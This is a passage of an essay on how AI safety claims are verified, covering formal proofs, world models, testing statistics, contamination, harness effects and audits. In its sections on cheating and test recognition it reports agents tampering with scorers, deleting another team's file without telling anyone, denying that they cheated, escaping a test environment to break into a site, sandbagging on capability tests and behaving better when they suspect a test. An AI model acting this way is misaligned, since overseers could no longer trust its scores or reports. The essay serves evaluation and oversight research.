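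Some circularity remains, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But many unrelated programs can check the same Lean proof, so Lean users are much better protected than users of neural-network verifiers.

### Whether the statement means what people think

As with any specification, people have to judge whether a formal statement captures what its author meant. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although no proof of it can exist. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof, which people may mistake for a proof of the intended statement.

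This can easily happen when readers see only that a paper "comes with Lean code". Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The definitions needed to state the theorem take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already agreed on the definitions.

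Proofs about programs used to take a great deal of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, who spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding. Langley expects language models to remove much of this work, since once the statement to be proved is correct, it matters only that a proof exists.

An early example came in February 2026, when a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the AI proved that compressing data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is shorter than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). De Moura (2026), in the slides *Lean*, describes this as a proof "for every possible input", but the theorem covers only data below that size.

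This guarantee is valuable because the program will never silently corrupt a file within the size limit. But the theorem doesn't guarantee any compression, since a pair of programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce, such as a damaged download or a file that an attacker wrote. And it applies to the Lean translation, so the C library that most people use is no safer than before. The test suite may check some of these points, but tests don't prove them. Someone has to read the theorem to find these gaps, but that is easy because it is only a few lines long.

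### One action, three parts

Unlike the validity of a proof, the safety of an action depends on its circumstances. Whether it is safe to open a valve, for example, depends on the pipe, the pressure and who is standing nearby. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability of failure.

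Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir and proposes to release 40 cubic metres of water per second for the next ten hours.

The world model contains the reservoir's surface area, 2 million square metres, and its level, which a gauge puts at 97 metres, give or take 0.1. Rain is falling, and the inflow could be anything from 20 to 120 cubic metres per second. The model gives no probabilities within that range. If the inflow is constant, the level after t seconds is

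h(t) = h(0) + (inflow − release) × t / 2,000,000.

The specification requires the level to stay at or below 98.5 metres to protect the dam, and the release to stay at or below 100 cubic metres per second to protect a town downstream.

The verifier assumes the worst case, a true level of 97.1 metres and a constant inflow of 120. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the level would reach 97.1 + 80 × 36,000 / 2,000,000 = 98.54 metres. The verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes to release 60. The worst case is now 97.1 + 1.08 = 98.18 metres, so the gates may move. No permitted inflow can raise the level faster than a constant 120, so this one calculation covers every pattern of rain within the range.

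People don't have to know how the AI arrived at either number, but they do have to understand the world model and the specification. Some of the need for transparency therefore shifts from the AI to these two documents. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that this may often be a good exchange. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

The guarantee applies only to the reservoir described by the equation. In reality, a cloudburst could push the inflow to 150, or a gate could jam. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each period, a property proven for n periods holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 for each ten-hour period, that lower bound is about 92% over a year. The estimate of ε has to come from rainfall records and experience with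 gates, not from the proof. The paper also recommends monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over.

Most settings are more complicated than a reservoir. Where engineers can't write the equations by hand, a program has to learn the world model from data, and learned models can be confidently wrong in new situations. A model could predict a reservoir's inflow well on 99 days out of 100 and still fail on the day of a flood. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a learned world model is safe.

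Bloomfield and Rushby point out another difficulty. A safeguard has to know the current state of the world, and often only AI can supply that information. A gauge can measure a water level, but a program that guards a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, usually with a neural network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby favour safeguards, but they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

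### From gatekeepers to firewalls

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, made a broader proposal in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. They want proofs to extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken formally verified software by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that run it. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then combine them into larger systems. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them.

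The best-funded attempt to put such ideas into practice may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, hoping also to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

Both aims have since changed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that specialised ones were no longer worth funding. ARIA cancelled that strand and moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates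 on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. There is good precedent in an earlier American programme, where verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But a verified firewall protects against AI-assisted attacks and doesn't guarantee anything about what an AI will do. ARIA still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later, but for now its programme has moved towards problems whose specifications people know how to write.

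### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proving a whole AI system safe will not work in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not cause it to fail, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

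Harm to people is even harder to model. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what the field could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

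In one passage, Dalrymple and colleagues propose only to stop synthesisers from making certain pathogens, but a later example in their paper has an AI verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit for any given sequence. One commenter on Dickson's essay calls the objection unfair, saying that the proposal was only the narrower one, which requires no simulated bodies. The objection has little force against a list of forbidden sequences, but it is strong against the broader goal.

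In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro also replies, among other points, that a proof need not simulate anything. A weight on an ideal spring keeps its total energy E, so its displacement can never exceed √(2E/k), where k is the spring's stiffness. This is correct, and the reservoir calculation works in a similar way. But such a proof depends on finding a simple quantity that limits the behaviour, and another commenter doubts that one exists for minds built from neural networks. Omohundro answers that engineers should build systems whose safety they can prove, and refuse any action for which an AI cannot supply a proof.

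Omohundro's other main example is bridges. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges, and Lean could certify that an AI's design follows them. This would be useful, but people trust those rules because bridges built to them have stood for a long time. The proof would let engineers apply that experience to a new design. No such experience exists for an AI that does something unprecedented.

Another commenter shows that the problem arises in software as well as biology. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The programmer can prove that the program meets its specification, but to prove that it harms nothing else, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might affect, including their undiscovered faults.

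Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this. They argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. That seems right, and is perhaps the best reason to build one. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one way to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

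Two years of progress have settled one part of the dispute. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with world models or specifications, at least until it became superhuman. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the shortage of proofs is easing quickly. Ammann now writes that, as proofs scale up, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. Ammann also agrees with Dickson that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has no direct way to check this.

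### Tasks with a complete specification

A specification is complete if every output that meets it is acceptable. Mathematics comes closest, because any valid proof of the right statement will do. Specifications for the answers of arithmetic circuits can also be complete, since a published standard fixes the correct result for every pair of numbers. In code translation, the old program can serve as the specification for the new one, although a faithful translation will reproduce its bugs. For most other software, a specification can cover the important properties but seldom everything users care about, as the zlib theorem shows.

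A specification for a physical system can be complete only relative to a model. That can be enough for a reservoir, where the equations are simple and people can measure how often the equations fail. A synthesiser can provably refuse every sequence on a list, but no list contains every harmful sequence. Nobody has a complete specification for advice to people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

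Even there, developers can separate out a part that a program can check. They could require the medical assistant to enter every dose in a form, with the drug and the patient's age and weight, and remove any dose from the rest of the reply. A short program, proved correct, could then compare each entry with the formulary and block any that exceeded the maximum. The guarantee would cover every form, whichever language model filled it in, as long as the patient's details were correct. It would not cover the assistant's other advice, such as telling a man with chest pain to wait until Monday.

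## Testing on cases the system has not seen

A doctor can judge whether the medical assistant's reply about chest pain is dangerous, even without a complete specification for such advice. So developers test the assistant by asking it questions, having people or programs grade the replies, and inferring from the grades how it will answer other questions.

A high test score doesn't show that a system will do well on new questions if the test questions were used to build it. A program could store 500 questions with a doctor's answer to each, and give the same reply to everything else. It would score 100% on those 500 questions and be useless for any others. A neural network can do something similar, though less crudely, because training rewards low error on the training examples whether the network memorises them or learns a general rule. Testing the system on held-out cases, which nobody used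 to build or tune it, can show whether it has learned a general rule or only memorised examples.

The cases also have to come from the right population. Pharmacists' questions are a poor substitute for patients' own, because patients misspell drug names, leave out their other medicines and ask three things at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability is always specific to the environment it is used in. The same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers could not predict its reliability at one site from tests at another. For the assistant, the simplest solution is to test it on a random sample of the questions patients really send. Even then, a sample from July may not represent the questions they send in flu season.

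### What a clean run establishes

Suppose the assistant replies dangerously to a proportion p of patients' questions, and a tester draws n of these questions at random, each independently of the others. The chance that any one reply is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that they are all safe. A large p would make this result very unlikely. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

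(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. For 300 clean replies, the exact formula gives 0.99%.

Large companies' systems can answer a billion requests a day. The table shows how many failures a day such a system could still produce after a test run with no failures.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
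|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that, however good the system is.

Marking the replies is harder than running the three million tests needed for a limit of one in a million, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a doctor needs one minute for each reply, three million replies take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the marker, but markers miss some dangerous replies. If the marker catches only half of them, the limit after a run in which it finds none doubles to about 6/n. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human feedback made language models' wrong answers more convincing to the people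 judging them, so the share that a marker catches can also fall as models improve.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests. If developers fix the fault, the new version needs its own run of new questions without a failure, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the software for a long time afterwards without it causing a failure. This matters more for neural networks, where further training can change weights throughout the network.

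Littlewood and Strigini also give a second calculation, which many readers will find easier to interpret. It starts from an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and updates that observer's beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, after three million replies without a failure, there is a roughly even chance of a failure within the next three million. A system handling a billion requests a day processes three million in less than five minutes.

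The limits of such testing were known in aviation long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing a single computer would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 together would take 114 years. Such a strict requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

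Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than it runs in use, they can measure even very low failure rates. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Some AI systems are like this, such as one that plans a hospital's staffing once a month. Butler and Finelli add that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

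Finding and fixing faults one by one does not overcome the limit. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Rare faults remain long after testing has exposed the common ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

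Testing therefore can't supply most of the evidence for very low failure rates. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure must more or less believe this before testing starts. A proof could justify that belief, and so could understanding how the system works, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby ask for such understanding.

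All of this assumes that the test cases are independent, representative and previously unseen. These assumptions can fail in several ways, and a larger sample does not correct for any of these failures.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains many published tests along with their answers. Contamination, the presence of test cases or close copies of them in the training data, turns a held-out test back into a test of memory. If a model would get 60% of new questions right and has memorised a fifth of the test, it scores 20% + 80% × 60%, or 68%. Contamination also weakens the evidence from a run with no errors. If 100 of the 300 questions were in the training data, only the other 200 count, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%.

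Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect in 2024. GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, had become a standard test of mathematical reasoning. The researchers wrote about 1,200 new problems, matched them to the originals for difficulty, and gave models both sets. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had partly memorised those problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap. A score on a public test is therefore not always inflated, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is.

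The best remedy is to write new questions after training ends, but this is expensive and works only until somebody publishes the questions. Keeping the questions private is cheaper. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan does not publish the test items, so that they stay out of training data.

Some tests are more private than others, though. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question put to the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning, reports commercial models' results on a set of games it calls "semi-private". Competitions can be stricter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning entries in the foundation's latest contest can run offline, so no outside company has to see the questions. The best entry scored 91.25% on the private version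 of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Contamination is a poor explanation for such a large rise, because nobody outside could read the puzzles.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or the marking is right, so it matters who holds the questions and who runs the test.

### Tuning against the same test

A test can lose its value even if none of the questions enter the training data. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the assistant, each of which fails on 1% of questions, and tests them all on the same 300. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. If the results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version does. The developer can then release that version and truthfully report 300 tests without a failure.

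The correction is simple if the developer fixes the number of versions in advance. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% across 20 versions, each version's chance has to be 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%. This takes only about 600 questions instead of 300. But developers usually look at the results, change the model in response, and test again. Each round passes some information about the test into the model.

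In an extreme example, 501 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. A tester scores each program and reverses all the answers of any that gets fewer than half right. The programs now score about 1.3 percentage points above chance on average. These small advantages add up when the programs vote, so the majority answer is right on about 71% of these questions, though it is still no better than a coin toss on new ones. Nobody trained the programs on the test, and the only information that leaked was one score for each program.

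Cynthia Dwork and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this experiment in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). They generated data with random labels, so no method could be right more than half the time. An analyst then used the held-out data to choose which variables to include. The resulting classifier appeared to be right more than 60% of the time on the same held-out data.

Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

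1. The analyst proposes a model or a measurement, and the program computes the result on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result. The analyst learns only that there was no serious disagreement.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
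4. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data.

The noise hides the details of individual cases that the coin-tossing programs exploited. Dwork and colleagues proved that the answers stay accurate for a very large number of questions, as long as few of them trigger the third step. With this method, the classifier in their experiment scored about 50%, as it should.

It is unclear how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old test also did best on the new one, and their advantage over weaker models grew. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that the drop was not caused by tuning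 models to the reused test.

That is more reassuring for average scores than for safety tests. A classifier's accuracy depends on thousands of images, and a developer can't easily fix each one. But a developer whose assistant fails 4 safety questions out of 300 can train it on those four topics and run the same 300 again. A clean result would show that the developer had fixed four faults, but very little about the faults that the 300 questions missed.

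### One model, two scores

An AI model can't play a game or repair a program by itself. Other software, which testers call a harness, has to pass it the current state of the task, carry out its actions, and control how much of its earlier work it can see. A claim about how an AI system behaves is therefore a claim about a particular harness as well as a particular version of the model.

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

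ARC Prize had described both harnesses two months earlier, when it tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize calls opaque, and condenses long sessions so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

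| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter at medium effort added 60 percentage points, while going from medium to maximum effort with the standard harness added 24. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for a full run at maximum effort.

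OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long sessions raised its scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

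Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, seems wrong, because a harness that preserves reasoning adds none of its own. Treating 62.7% as the model's true ability would be just as misleading, because the model got that score while repeatedly losing its earlier reasoning. A software company that plans to use Astra with the two settings on should look at the higher score. Someone comparing models from several developers has a reason to prefer the standard harness, which treats them all alike, although identical treatment may handicap some models more than others.

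The test set-up can also make a system look more dangerous than the public version. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, describes tests in which the two models attacked a simulated company network. It says that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public use. Such tests are a sensible way to find out what a model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards, but a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary user gets help with an attack.

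These problems are fairly easy to fix. Testers should publish the set-up with the score, run more than one set-up when the choice is disputable, and say which one resembles the intended use. ARC Prize does the first two. The trouble usually starts when someone repeats the score without describing the set-up.

### Agents that cheat

Many tests now set a task and use a program to check the result. An agent, a model that takes actions by itself, may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. It makes the score overstate the agent's ability, and it is also worth measuring because the agent might do the same in real use.

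Gray Swan measures cheating by AI agents with 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

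The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of 20 models, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. A model's developer is a poor predictor of this rate, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. In *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

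Differences this large are probably real, but the low rates are harder to interpret. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats very rarely everywhere, or that it cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, users whose work resembles that scenario would see much more cheating than other users. Running each variant five times gives a better estimate for that variant, but it doesn't add new kinds of task. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks people give agents, the upper limit on the share of tasks where it reliably cheats would be 11%.

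Other evidence about cheating does not give a rate. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cyber tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most would not admit it when asked. This refutes any claim that those models never cheat. But a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs, so "cheated" can describe both the best and the worst models in Gray Swan's table. The finding that most models would not admit cheating is perhaps more useful to testers, because it means they cannot rely on asking a model whether its score is honest.

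User reports can't show how often AI systems misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents so far. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe. The complaints come from real use, which no laboratory test can match. But nobody has verified them, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. If people used agents ten times as much and the agents were half as likely to misbehave in each session, the collection would still grow about five times faster.

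Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra warns users about reward hacking and calls the model "pretty misaligned", though Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Both may be right, because Mowshowitz also complains that the model does more than users asked for and aims at what an AI grader will like, and much of that may fall outside Gray Swan's definition of cheating or its 25 scenarios. Astra may also behave better in Gray Swan's tests than in use. The cheating rate alone can't show which explanation is correct.

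Cheating can also break the assumption that tests are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

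If a tester observes 300 agents in 30 teams of ten and sees no cheating, but one cheat would have spread to the whole team, the tester has made closer to 30 independent observations than 300. The upper limit on the cheating rate is then 9.5% rather than 1%. Testing the 300 agents one at a time would restore independence, but the result would apply only to agents that work alone, so the team has to be the unit of testing for agents that will work in teams. The same problem arises when testers use one agent for several tasks in a row. Vaid found that, on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

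When testers score an agent's ability, they can read the records of successful runs and count any in which the agent cheated as failures. They can also keep some checks hidden from the agent. Neither method is perfect, but a score published with its cheating rate is much easier to interpret. Testers also have to stop agents from looking up the answers during the test, even if the questions were kept out of the training data. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

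A model can also score below its actual ability. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that developers can prompt or train language models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on others. A poor score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. One check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks and test it again. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, that suggests the model already had the ability, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it.

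### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far treats the replies in a test as a sample of the replies that users will get. This is valid if the test questions are a random sample of users' questions and the model answers them as it would any others. The second condition may fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

Suppose the assistant replies dangerously to 1% of the questions it classifies as real and to none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 90% of test questions correctly and mistakes 10% of real questions for tests. The failure rate is then 0.1% in testing (10% of 1%) and 0.9% in use (90% of 1%). A tester with a million questions would report a rate of about 0.1%, with a narrow margin of error, while patients received dangerous replies nine times as often. If the assistant could distinguish tests from real use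 perfectly, no number of tests would reveal a failure.

The standard way to measure how well models can tell tests from real use comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues. They collected transcripts of both kinds and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. They scored the answers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, and people reached 0.92, as Konrad and colleagues also report. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

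A rough calculation suggests that a model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83 could fail much less often in tests than in use. Assume that its ratings for test and real transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that it suspects a test whenever a rating falls above the midpoint between them. It would then classify about 75% of each kind correctly. If it never failed when it suspected a test, its failure rate in use would be three times its rate in tests. The AUC figure dates from 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

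However, the calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model changes its behaviour whenever it recognises a test. If the model would act the same way regardless, recognising the test does not distort the measurement. Needham and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their result shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted.

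Developers try to measure how often a model notices, unprompted, that it may be in a test by counting how often it says so in its written reasoning or replies. An early example is Anthropic's September 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made such remarks in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. This count is a lower bound, because models don't write down everything that influences them. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. So if a newer model makes fewer remarks about being tested, it may be noticing fewer tests or just mentioning them less.

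To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the tester needs to run an experiment. The tester gives the model two versions of the same tasks, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks as much as possible like real use, and compares the failure rates. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers also weakened the internal activity that they associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. This experiment is cleverer because the task stays the same, but it depends on whether the researchers correctly identified what that activity represents.

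If the model fails equally often in both versions, testers have some reason to trust the score. But a model that recognises both versions as tests will behave the same in both, so equal failure rates don't rule out different behaviour in real use. Testers can reduce this risk by building the realistic version from records of real use, with the same standing instructions, tools and untidy files, and by checking that neither models nor people can tell the two apart.

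The surest method is to grade a random sample of real conversations after release, with users' consent and their personal details removed. The bound for zero failures then applies directly to deployed behaviour. The results come too late to help the patients in the sample, so the method suits failures that are common enough to find and mild enough to tolerate for a while. A hospital could reasonably use it to measure how often the assistant gives unclear advice, but would need to know before release how often the assistant misses a heart attack.

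## Independent replication and outside audits

The company that makes the medical assistant would normally test it before release, but the company has an interest in good results and can make honest mistakes that nobody inside it notices. A hospital might therefore want independent replication, in which a result is obtained again by people who did not produce it and do not depend on those who did. People use "independently verified" more loosely, for at least four kinds of check that catch different errors.

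### What each kind of check can catch

Suppose the company asks the assistant 1,000 questions from patients, has a program grade the replies, and reports that 10 (1%) were dangerous.

If outsiders re-ran the same test on the same model, they would find out whether the company had miscounted, tested a different version or published an unusually lucky run. In the competition for neural-network verifiers, the organisers run every tool themselves from the start. A re-run would still produce the same inflated score if some of the 1,000 questions were in the assistant's training data.

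Outsiders could also repeat the study with 1,000 new questions, which would expose contamination and tuning against the test. New cases can change the results considerably, as Goworek and colleagues found when they moved from MIT's original games to their own. Some findings about the internals of neural networks have also failed to replicate.

New questions won't reveal a fault that both studies share. Suppose the marking program recognises only half of all dangerous replies. The true rate is then about 2%, but outsiders who use the same program on new questions will get about 1% again, so the two studies will agree on the wrong figure. A different method, such as having doctors mark the replies, could reveal this, but a disagreement is harder to interpret. If the doctors find 2%, the program may be missing half the dangerous replies, or the doctors may have a stricter idea of what "dangerous"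 means. Somebody has to go through the replies on which they disagree to find out which.

A reviewer can also examine the company's own evidence without running a new test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this in May with Anthropic's report on the risks of automating its own research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Repeating the survey might have produced the same unreliable answers, so reviewing the reasoning was the better check. But a reviewer is less likely to detect false or missing data, because the company chooses what to hand over.

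### Proving which model was tested

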